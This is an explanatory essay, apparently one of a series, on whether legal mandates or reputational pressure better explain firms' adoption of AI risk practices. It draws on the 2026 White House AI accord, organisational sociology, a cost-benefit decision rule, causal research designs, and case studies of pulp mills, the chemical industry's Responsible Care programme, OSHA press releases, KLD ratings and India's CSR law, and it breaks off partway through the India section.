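# Do legal mandates or reputational pressure better predict whether firms adopt AI risk practices?

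## The question and how it can be tested

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can adopt risk practices, which are steps to find, reduce or disclose the harm their products may cause. Examples include hiring an auditor, testing a system before release, and publishing a policy on which systems they will hold back. People who study or regulate AI companies disagree about why firms adopt these practices. Some argue that a firm takes on a costly risk practice only under a legal mandate, a duty set by law that a public body or a court can enforce. Others argue that customers, staff and investors already punish carelessness and reward care, so a mandate mostly adds paperwork.

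Governments rely on an answer to this question when they choose between writing rules and accepting voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its terms include "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

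Reactions followed the familiar split over self-regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the companies' commitments as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions remain open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies stay free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He was blunter in an earlier commentary, *The empty national AI policy framework*: "Power does not regulate itself."

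Ganapini and Butalid (2025) argue in *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity* that the market rewards good AI risk management. In their account, buyers of AI systems need to trust the seller, so a company that manages risk well wins contracts that a careless one loses. It also has fewer failed projects. They cite a 2024 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 46% of executives named responsible AI as a top objective for competitive advantage, but executives' stated aims are weak evidence of what their companies do. Ganapini and Butalid also count regulation and public opinion as forces alongside market demand, and they expect the strongest effect where all three converge.

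Some state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws also want both voluntary agreements and government action. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who sponsored such laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on the leading AI laboratories to agree among themselves on a pace of development that third parties could verify. They sought a voluntary agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than government could act, but they said it should not replace government action. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that governments accept a standards proposal from the companies and make it enforceable.

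### Three kinds of pressure

Besides legal mandates, firms face two kinds of outside pressure. Reputational pressure is the expected loss or gain of customers, staff, partners or political goodwill because of what others learn about a firm's conduct. Investor pressure is demands from people who can vote or sell a firm's shares, or set the price at which it raises capital. A voluntary commitment, such as the White House accord, is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the firm breaks it, so any force it has must come mainly from reputation or investors.

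Sociologists classify the pressures on firms differently. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, and described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from the organisations on which a firm depends and from the expectations of the surrounding society. Mimetic pressure leads firms to copy others when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

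Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the cases behind the theory. WNET, a public television station in New York, relied on government funding, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It brought in consultants, who recommended the same top-down structure they were recommending elsewhere. The station came to resemble other broadcasters, although no statute required it to.

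Coercive pressure in this sense can come from a funder or a major customer as well as a statute, so it is broader than law in the legal sense. The scheme also includes imitation, which the dispute over AI tends to leave out. A company may publish a safety policy simply because its rivals have published one, with no regulator, customer or shareholder asking for it. Similar policies across many companies are therefore poor evidence of any particular pressure.

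Attempts to measure these forces across many settings have found small effects. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, pooled 234 results from 51 studies. The average correlation between pressure and similarity among organisations (where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.07 for coercive pressure, 0.09 for mimetic and 0.10 for normative, so each accounts for 1% or less of the variation. Laws and dependence on others' resources both predicted similarity, but the range of estimates for coercive pressure included zero, so the effect did not hold in every setting. *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, the published successor to that working paper, also concludes that social structure has a weak influence. Both works measure how similar organisations become, not how safely they behave. Even so, the small effects give little reason to expect one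 pressure to be the better predictor in general, which is a good reason to study particular laws and scandals.

### Three levels of adoption

"Adopting" a risk practice can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about evidence comes from mixing them up:

- **A document.** The firm publishes a policy, appoints an officer or signs a pledge.
- **An internal process.** Staff carry out the tests, reviews or audits that the document describes.
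- **A change in conduct or harm.** The firm delays a product, repairs it or withdraws it because of what the process found, or the harm itself falls.

A safety framework, for example, is a policy in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) describes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. A developer adopts the framework as a document by publishing it, as a process by running the tests, and as conduct by holding back a model that fails them.

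Sociologists have long studied the gap between these levels. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, its blueprint of offices, policies and programmes, from what its members do day to day. They argued that organisations often build formal structure to appear proper and responsible, because this brings support and protects them from blame, whether or not it improves the work. Their examples include No Smoking signs, which a firm needs "regardless of their enforcement" to avoid charges of negligence, and economic forecasts that reassure investors even if no one reads them.

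If managers in this position enforced every formal rule, they would disrupt the work, and if they measured results closely, they would document the mismatch. Organisations usually respond with what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily practice diverge from it. They state goals vaguely, avoid collecting performance data, and turn inspection into a ceremony. Outsiders often go along with this, since accrediting bodies and government agencies also find it easier to accept a credential than to check the work behind it. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, adds that decoupling is to be expected when outside expectations conflict with the demands of the task or with each other.

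The form of decoupling that matters most for AI risk practices is symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the document or office that others ask for but leaves its conduct largely unchanged. The firm need not be acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall, and they thought that public commitments can lead staff to make things work behind the scenes. A published policy may therefore be the start of a change in conduct, but researchers cannot tell from a count of published policies which ones lead to such a change.

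### A simple decision rule

It helps to write down the choice a firm faces. Suppose a practice costs *c* and would prevent a certain kind of failure. Then the firm adopts it when

**c < p(F + R) + B**

Here *F* is the legal penalty for a failure, *R* is the reputational loss, and *B* is the direct benefit of the practice, such as fewer faulty products or easier sales. *p* is the chance that a failure becomes known and somebody acts on it. If failure is itself uncertain, *p* also includes the chance that it happens. Investors selling after a scandal counts toward *R*, and investors offering cheaper capital to careful firms counts toward *B*.

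The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974) treated an offender as someone who compares the expected gain from an offence with the gain from spending the same time and resources elsewhere. Raising either the probability or severity of punishment can therefore change the decision. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe probability has the greater effect, though he found that none of the prominent theories explained this.

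Suppose a practice costs 2 million dollars and has no direct benefit, and the legal penalty and reputational loss for going without it are 5 million each. If *p*, the chance of detection and response, is 0.10, the expected loss is 0.10 × 10 million, or 1 million. That is less than the practice costs, so the firm does nothing. If *p* rises to 0.25, the expected loss becomes 2.5 million and the firm adopts the practice, even though the penalty and reputational loss have not changed. The tipping point is 0.20, where the expected loss equals the cost of the practice.

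A legislature that left *p* at 0.10 and relied on fines alone would have to raise the penalty above 15 million, three times its starting level, to get the same decision. Better detection increases the expected loss from both *F* and *R*, while a larger fine increases only the expected loss from *F*. This is the main reason for third-party verification, in which someone the firm does not control checks its claims. However, inspectors and auditors cost money, as do the police and courts whose rising cost Becker's model includes.

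The chance of detection may also differ between regulators and the public. An inspector can find a fault that never reaches the newspapers, and a leaked memo can drive away customers even if the firm broke no law. Using two probabilities is then more accurate, and the expected loss becomes *p*<sub>F</sub>*F* + *p*<sub>R</sub>*R*. If each penalty is still 5 million, but the regulator acts on a failure with probability 0.05 and the public with probability 0.40, the expected legal loss is 0.25 million and the expected reputational loss is 2 million. Together they exceed the cost, and about 89% of the pressure is reputational even though the two penalties are equal.

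The same arithmetic leads to symbolic compliance. A policy document might cost $50,000, and a firm without one is almost certain to be challenged because anyone can see whether it exists. Changing its conduct might cost the firm $2 million, and few outsiders can tell whether it has done so. A firm that follows the rule will publish the document without changing its conduct.

The rule makes the simplifying assumptions that managers can estimate these quantities, that they weigh a small chance of a large loss in proportion, and that the practice prevents the failure completely. If the practice only halved the risk, the saving in the second example would fall to 1.25 million and the firm would again not adopt it. Much of what Ganapini and Butalid describe in their argument, such as more reliable projects and a better position in procurement, belongs in *B*. Where *B* alone exceeds *c*, a firm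 will adopt the practice even without legal or reputational pressure, so its adoption is not evidence of how strong either pressure is.

### Why the pressures are hard to separate

A pressure predicts adoption if knowing that a firm faces it helps an observer guess whether the firm adopts AI risk practices. It causes adoption if the firm would not have adopted them without it. A forecaster may need only to know what predicts adoption, but a legislator who wants to change what firms do needs to know what causes it.

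Selection effects are the most common reason that a pressure can predict a practice without causing it. Suppose 90% of the firms that signed a pledge use outside testers, compared with 30% of those that did not. Signing predicts testing very well, but if the signatories already used outside testers and signed because they would not have to change anything, the pledge had no effect on their testing. Selection may also affect the broader literature. Heugens and Lander found that studies comparing organisations at one point in time report larger effects than studies following them over time. They suggest that organisations become more alike in episodes and then diverge, but pre-existing differences between organisations would produce much the same pattern.

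Firms may change their practices before an expected law applies, which can hide the law's influence. Ganapini and Butalid report that Microsoft aligned its AI development principles with emerging regulations, which made it quicker to adapt to requirements such as those of the European Union's AI Act. A researcher who compared the company just before and just after its legal duties began would see little change, and might wrongly conclude that the law had no effect. The White House accord raises the same problem, since its text includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A signatory that hires an auditor could be protecting its reputation, preparing for a law, or hoping to make one unnecessary.

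Firm size also makes the effects of law and reputation hard to separate. Large companies attract more press coverage, have more institutional shareholders, and more often fall within the scope of a law that exempts small businesses, so these three pressures tend to rise together. Large companies can also spread the cost of a compliance department over more sales. A simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters may therefore mostly compare big firms with small ones.

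Some laws work through publicity. A statute may require firms to publish an audit but impose only a small fine for not publishing. If firms then improve because they fear what customers will read, the fine had little direct effect, but without the statute customers would have had no audit to read. In the terms of the decision rule, the law raised *p*<sub>R</sub>. Law and reputation were both necessary for the change, so it makes no sense to ask which one "really" caused it.

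Promises can also acquire legal weight. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argues that the safety pledges seven AI companies made at the White House in 2023 would generate documents that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could use as evidence when policing deceptive and unfair practices. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, go further and call the same pledges "anything but voluntary". They speculate that officials may have offered concessions to companies that signed and threatened those that refused. Even the possibility means the pledges cannot serve as a clean test of reputational pressure alone.

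### Two research designs

Economists have two standard ways of getting closer to causes when they cannot assign laws to firms at random.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that a law covers with the change in a group that it does not. Suppose 40% of covered firms ran audits before the law and 70% after, while the share among uncovered firms rose from 35% to 50%. Covered firms gained 30 percentage points, but uncovered firms gained 15 without the law, perhaps because of an industry-wide scandal. The estimated effect of the law is the remaining 15 points. This subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having started out more careful.

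The estimate is right only if adoption would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law. This condition fails if covered firms start early because they expect the law, or if uncovered firms follow it anyway. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, binds many companies elsewhere that serve people in Europe, so firms outside Europe can't be assumed to be an unaffected comparison group.

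Regression discontinuity compares firms just above and just below a cut-off. If a law applies to firms with 500 or more employees, a firm with 498 and a firm with 503 are probably alike in most ways except their legal duties. A researcher plots adoption against firm size and looks for a jump at 500. A clear jump is good evidence that the law caused it, because size, press attention and investor interest all change gradually across the line. The design fails if firms can choose their side, for instance by stopping recruitment at 499, so researchers check for an unusual number of firms just below the threshold. Even a sound result describes firms near the cut-off and may not hold for a company a hundred times larger.

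Both designs need many firms, including some that the law doesn't cover. There are few frontier developers, and a new statute or a scandal tends to affect most of them at once. To study them, researchers have to rely largely on timing, by looking at what a company changed, at which of the three levels, and whether the change followed a law, a public failure or a demand from investors.

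## Pulp mills, chemical plants and workplace inspections

Researchers can test the effects of legal and reputational pressure more directly in heavy industry than in AI. Heavy industry has many similar plants, some of the laws are decades old, and companies have to report much of their pollution to the government. Researchers can therefore study how companies behave and what harm they cause, as well as their policies and audits.

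### Pulp mills and the "social licence"

A pulp mill uses chemicals to turn wood into fibre for paper, and its waste water can poison aquatic life. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, compared 14 mills that used the same production technology. Four were in British Columbia, four in Washington state, three in Georgia, and three in Australia and New Zealand. The researchers chose eight mills for their location alone, three for an excellent environmental reputation, two for an average or poor one, and one because it shared an owner with two others, so the sample was not random.

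Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton conducted about 70 interviews, as they report in a companion paper, *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (2002). They also collected figures for 1998 and 1999 on three kinds of water pollution: organic matter, suspended particles, and chlorinated compounds, which serve as a proxy for dioxins. They had comparable figures on organic matter and suspended particles for 12 mills, and on chlorinated compounds for nine.

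Mills had become much cleaner over the preceding decades. Between 1990 and 1999, British Columbia's 22 pulp mills cut their discharges of organic matter per ton of pulp by 91%, of suspended particles by 50%, and of chlorinated compounds by 83%. The gap between the best and worst mills also narrowed. Kagan and colleagues attribute this shared improvement mainly to regulation. The largest reductions came from two expensive investments, secondary wastewater treatment and a switch from elemental chlorine to chlorine dioxide for bleaching. Companies often made these investments before a rule applied, because it was pending or they expected it (an anticipation effect).

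Regulation also protected the companies that were willing to spend. Pulp is a commodity, so a mill that pays for cleaner equipment when its competitors don't can rarely charge more for its product. One Canadian mill tried to run without chlorine compounds, lost too much money and gave up the attempt. When a rule binds every mill, those willing to invest know that their competitors will have to make the same investment.

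Regulation explained much less of the difference between mills. The three mills with the lowest discharges of organic matter released 23% as much as the three with the highest, and the dirtier mills were not larger. American regulators had a reputation for strict rules and quick penalties, while regulators in the other countries relied more on negotiation. Yet American mills were as likely to be in the bottom half of the ranking as in the top half. Each mill's permit limits also predicted its discharges poorly. The correlation was 0.46 for organic matter and 0.30 for particles, and neither was statistically significant among the nine mills with data.

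On average, the mills discharged 37% of the organic matter and particles that their permits allowed. Part of this margin may be due to the law, since a mill that aims well below its limit is less likely to exceed it by accident. But managers also explained the margin by their "social licence", which Gunningham and colleagues describe as the degree to which local communities and wider society accept a company's activities. Neighbours, activists and the press enforce this licence through complaints, bad publicity and boycotts, so it is largely a local form of reputational pressure. Managers at one mill said they feared the public and media reaction to breaking a rule more than the legal penalty.

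Two American mills under the same state and federal laws, which Kagan and colleagues call TS and JF to protect their identities, show the difference local pressure can make. TS stands on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in full view of office workers and commuters. Its environmental manager met most of the local environmental groups two or three times a month, and the company invited activists to its permit negotiations. When a pipe burst and foam spread across the bay, TS shut the mill and phoned both the regulators and the community. JF is the main employer in a small, isolated town. Activists rarely asked about it, and its managers described no voluntary measures to win their trust. TS was among the best mills at controlling organic matter and JF was among the worst, even though JF belonged to a larger company with more money.

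Distant customers could have a similar effect. The mill with the lowest discharges of chlorinated compounds made pulp for nappies, and had decided in 1989 to cut those discharges because European customers were worried about dioxins. Other American mills sold less abroad, so European opinion mattered less to them.

Managers responded to pressure in different ways. TS became open to activists only after its management changed. A New Zealand mill targeted by Greenpeace took individual protesters to court and ran its own publicity campaign. It had the weakest record in the sample on organic matter and particles. The researchers therefore sorted the mills into five types, from "Environmental Laggards" to "True Believers", by how actively managers looked for improvements, responded to outside demands and built reliable routines. They did this before analysing the pollution data so that the results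 could not influence their judgement. The correlation between management type and cleaner performance was 0.76 for organic matter, 0.66 for particles and 0.57 for chlorinated compounds.

These correlations are high, but management type is not independent of the other pressures. The score included how managers responded to neighbours and activists, so it partly measures the effect of the social licence. Mills whose parent companies had higher profit margins in the early 1990s also tended to have more committed managers and lower discharges at the end of the decade. With only 14 mills, Kagan and colleagues could not estimate these effects separately, and they found no way to quantify social pressure.

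Law may have mattered more than reputation, even though reputation better explained the differences between firms. A pressure that affects every firm equally can't explain why they differ, however strong it is. Suppose a rule cuts every mill's discharge from 100 tons to 20, and community pressure then cuts it to 15 at half of the mills. Community pressure would explain the whole difference between the mills, but the rule would account for 80 of the 85 tons cut at the cleanest ones.

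Timing can mislead in the same way. US rules made mills install secondary treatment in the 1970s, while Canadian coastal mills did not have to until the 1990s. By 1998 the Canadian mills therefore had newer equipment and, on average, lower discharges of organic matter and particles. A comparison in that year would make the government that acted later look more effective.

### Responsible Care and a shared reputation

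The chemical industry tried to repair its reputation collectively. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

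The codes prescribed procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions in waste but let each company decide how large they should be. Wheeler criticises the same freedom in the White House accord. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

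A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to leave good practices to others. Suppose 160 companies of equal size share one reputation, and one of them can spend $2 million on a practice that saves the industry $100 million in lost goodwill. Its share of the savings is only $625,000, so under the decision rule in the last section it does not adopt the practice. A company with a fifth of the industry's sales would gain $20 million and adopt it. Small members therefore have the most to gain from displaying the label without adopting the practices.

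King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of toxic emissions that larger US plants have had to report since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and about 160 in 1996.

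A simple count of pounds emitted would be misleading, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency response when a plant spills it. The threshold is 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol but one pound for highly toxic substances such as arsenic, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit:

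**E\* = α + β₁s + β₂s²**

Here *s* is the number of employees, and King and Lenox estimated α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each branch of the industry in each year. A plant's score is the standardised gap between its actual emissions and *E\**. A positive score means the plant pollutes more than others of its size in the same branch.

From the start, members were larger and better known than other companies, and their plants were dirtier than expected for their size and branch of industry. This is a selection effect, and it is what one would expect if poor performers wanted the protection of the label.

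In King and Lenox's main regressions, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year compared with a standard deviation of about 0.40 in yearly changes. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between companies. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant. This test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore warn against claiming that the code slowed members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up.

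King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. They suggest that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to non-members. They had also warned that an industry code can act as a "smoke screen", which protects bad companies by making them look like good ones. Two more innocent explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were, or they may already have made the easy improvements.

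Later researchers tried to account more thoroughly for the fact that companies chose to join, which could bias a simple comparison in either direction. The code would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, and better than it was if they joined because they already planned to cut pollution.

In a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. This makes all of its plants more likely to be members, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey rules don't cover. The researchers can then test whether plants like the one in Louisiana become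 cleaner when membership rises for this reason.

They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution per employee from membership. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%. The method assumes that a company such as Dow does not apply what it learns at a plant in New Jersey to its plant in Louisiana. If it did, the Louisiana plant would tend to look cleaner, so this could not easily explain why member plants looked worse. A later draft paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), also found higher emissions at member plants than at others.

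Accidents followed a different pattern. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite research finding that membership reduced accidents between 1988 and 2001. Their own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no significant reduction, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or other companies may have caught up. Even if nobody checks whether a company follows the code, it has more to gain from preventing accidents than from reducing routine emissions, because an explosion damages its own plant and staff and is hard to hide.

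Outsiders had little success when they tried to check. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

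### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the industry had accepted that the code needed reform. Its trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, approved mandatory certification by independent auditors. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie answered Lenox's criticism by pointing out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. In the same article, Lenox credited the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since written that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

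Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members before and after the move to third-party verification.

In the published version of their certification study (2019), Vidovic and her co-authors compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Both teams corrected for companies' choice to join. These results do not rule out a small benefit.

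One likely reason is that the auditors verified the document and the internal process, so a plant could pass without changing how much it polluted. Vidovic and colleagues explain that certification requires a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but does not set a maximum level of emissions.

Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Auditors who confirmed that a member had the required systems were therefore often confirming something the law also required of non-members. Comparing the two groups would show little difference even if the systems were useful.

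King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the nuclear power industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants and the federal regulator can act on the findings. The institute has twice revealed its assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Drawing on earlier research by Joseph Rees, they argue that this threat helped the scheme succeed. But the nuclear scheme had other advantages, including fewer companies and less competition between them. In his later article, King lists impartial checks and outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, among the features of effective schemes. Responsible Care gained outside checks in 2005, but its auditors had no comparable power to punish.

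### Press releases about workplace safety

In 2009 David Michaels, director of the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), decided to issue a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of $40,000 or more. He called this "regulation by shaming", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*. OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*.

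In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) treated the cut-off as a natural experiment and applied a regression discontinuity design to it. A workplace fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 have probably broken similar rules, but only the second appears in a press release. Johnson was interested in both the company that OSHA named and other workplaces that might have heard the news. If compliance at those other workplaces jumps when a nearby workplace's fine crosses $40,000, the publicity is the likely cause. His sample covered 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

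After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces substantially improved their compliance and had fewer occupational injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Nearby workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them, according to JLC's *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance*.

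A press release can reach many employers at once, which may explain why the number seems so large. If an inspection improves only the workplace that the inspector visits, and a release improves 200 other workplaces by 5% more than an inspection would, the release is worth 210 inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft distinguishes this general deterrence, which changes the behaviour of firms that want to avoid being named next, from specific deterrence, which changes the behaviour of the firm that the regulator names.

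Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. Staff who read about dangerous conditions at a nearby plant may ask about conditions at their own. Publicity may therefore have less effect where unions and local newspapers are weak. The American Economic Association, in a feature on the study, points out that both have declined, although workers can now use social media to publicise bad practices.

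The press releases may have worked through fear of fines rather than reputation. An employer who reads one learns that OSHA is inspecting workplaces in the area and imposing large fines, and may then improve safety to avoid a fine, without caring what anyone else thinks. We cannot use the $40,000 cut-off to separate these explanations, because the same press release increases both fear of bad publicity and awareness of enforcement. In the decision rule, the release could raise either *p*<sub>R</sub>, the chance that the public reacts to a failure, or *p*<sub>F</sub>, the chance that the regulator punishes it.

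The evidence about workers supports the reputational explanation, but reputational pressure and legal enforcement probably work together. The policy also depended on enforcement because OSHA could publicise a violation only after an inspector had found it and the agency had proposed a fine. The figure of 210 therefore describes the value of adding publicity to an existing inspection programme, and does not show that publicity could replace inspections.

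The design's usual limits apply here too. An employer might negotiate a fine down from $41,000 to $39,000 to stay out of the news, and the result may hold only for fines of around $40,000. A release about a much larger fine might frighten other employers more, or they might dismiss it as an extreme case.

### How firms respond to poor ratings

A private organisation can also publish unwelcome facts. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings by KLD, which rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or the expected benefit was large.

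Companies that care about their image might seek out ratings, which would create a selection effect. In *Shamed and Able*, a 2007 version of the study, Chatterji and Toffel avoided part of this problem by using the agency's expansion of its coverage to companies that had not asked for a rating. In data on more than 650 US firms, poorly rated companies that could improve at low cost improved the most. The decision rule predicts this, since a given reputational loss is more likely to exceed the cost of a cheap practice.

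Companies with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth's summary, *One way to tame polluters*. Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated* reports that companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve. A bad rating may be more threatening when a regulator is already watching, so the effects of reputation and law are hard to separate here too.

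Some of the improvement might have happened without the ratings. King and Lenox found that unusually dirty companies tended to improve faster in the following year, and one possible reason was chance. A plant with an accidental release looks bad that year and better the next, even if its managers change nothing. Agencies give companies poor ratings after bad years, so part of the apparent response to a poor rating could be a return to normal. Comparing these companies with unrated ones solves this problem only if both groups started out equally dirty.

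The quality of the rating also matters. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, in *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?*, checked KLD's ratings against companies' environmental records. KLD's "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

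Praise may even be counterproductive. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that a favourable rating in some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, led companies to perform worse afterwards. A company that already has a good name may see less reason to keep spending on it.

Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found, according to Chicago Booth, that rated companies cut their emissions more when their peers were also rated, and that rated peers could influence unrated companies too. The effect on unrated companies resembles the response of nearby workplaces to OSHA's press releases, although no regulator had announced a fine.

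### Specific facts and shared labels

These cases suggest that reputational pressure works when a credible body publishes specific facts about a named company, but not when an entire industry shares a label that nobody checks. OSHA's press releases and KLD's "concerns" fit the first part, and the early pollution results from Responsible Care fit the second, though the details complicate this pattern.

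The Toxic Release Inventory was already listing each chemical plant's emissions every year when members of Responsible Care were falling behind. But an ordinary reader could not easily tell from a list of chemicals and weights whether a plant was unusually dirty. King and Lenox had to adjust for toxicity, size and type of business to find out. The Responsible Care label was much easier to understand, even though it contained less information. Publishing facts may therefore do little unless someone turns them into a judgement about a particular company.

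Certification is also a problem for the claim, because researchers could not detect an improvement even when independent auditors checked the label after 2005. Checking helps only if the auditors examine something that matters to the public and a bad result has consequences. In contrast, the early fall in accidents suggests that members improved safety without independent checks. However, companies had their own reasons to prevent accidents, and the public could see a serious one without an auditor's help.

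Neighbours of pulp mills could see and smell the pollution, so they did not need a rating agency to tell them about it. TS and JF differed in how many people were watching and whether those people had any leverage. TS was in a city that no longer needed a pulp mill, while many of JF's neighbours depended on the mill for their jobs. The consequences of the same discharge for a company can therefore vary greatly from town to town.

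A more accurate claim is that reputational pressure is strongest when people can connect a specific failure to a specific company and can penalise the company for it. The cases do not prove this, because they also differ in industry, type of harm and period. Nor do they show reputational pressure working without law. Regulators issued the pulp mills' permits, required chemical plants to report their emissions, and found the violations that OSHA publicised. The companies KLD rated already had to obey environmental law. Governments have since tried to extend this kind of public scrutiny by requiring companies to report on their own social conduct.

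## Laws that compel corporate social responsibility

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) covers a company's charity and its efforts to reduce harm beyond what the law requires. Because CSR was traditionally voluntary, companies practiced it mainly for the sake of their reputation. Some governments have since written parts of it into law. India set an amount for larger companies to spend on CSR, while China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States made companies publish information about their conduct without requiring them to change it.

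### India's 2% rule

The Companies Act of 2013 made India the first country to set a spending level for corporate social responsibility (CSR). As Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) explain in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, the law covers any company with net profits above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), sales above 10 billion rupees or net worth above 5 billion rupees. Its board must set up a CSR committee and publish a policy. The company must also spend at least 2% of its average profit over the past three years on causes such as education, health or the environment, or explain why it did not. Spending in the normal course of business does not count.

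The fines are small. A company that neither spends nor explains owes 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or 374,000 rupees (about $5,750) over a year. Each officer at fault owes the same. For a company with a profit of 1 billion rupees, 2% is 20 million rupees. Even if the government were certain to fine the company and ten officers, the total would be about 4 million. The company could also avoid the fines by writing an explanation, which costs almost nothing. In the decision rule, the legal penalty *F* is therefore too low to make such a company spend the money.

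Many companies spent the money anyway. Dharmapala and Khanna compared nearly 4,000 firms above and below the thresholds from 2012 to 2015. The share of firms with any CSR spending rose by 33 percentage points more among those above the thresholds than among those below. Average spending rose by about 6 million rupees, or 9% of what firms with a CSR budget had been spending.

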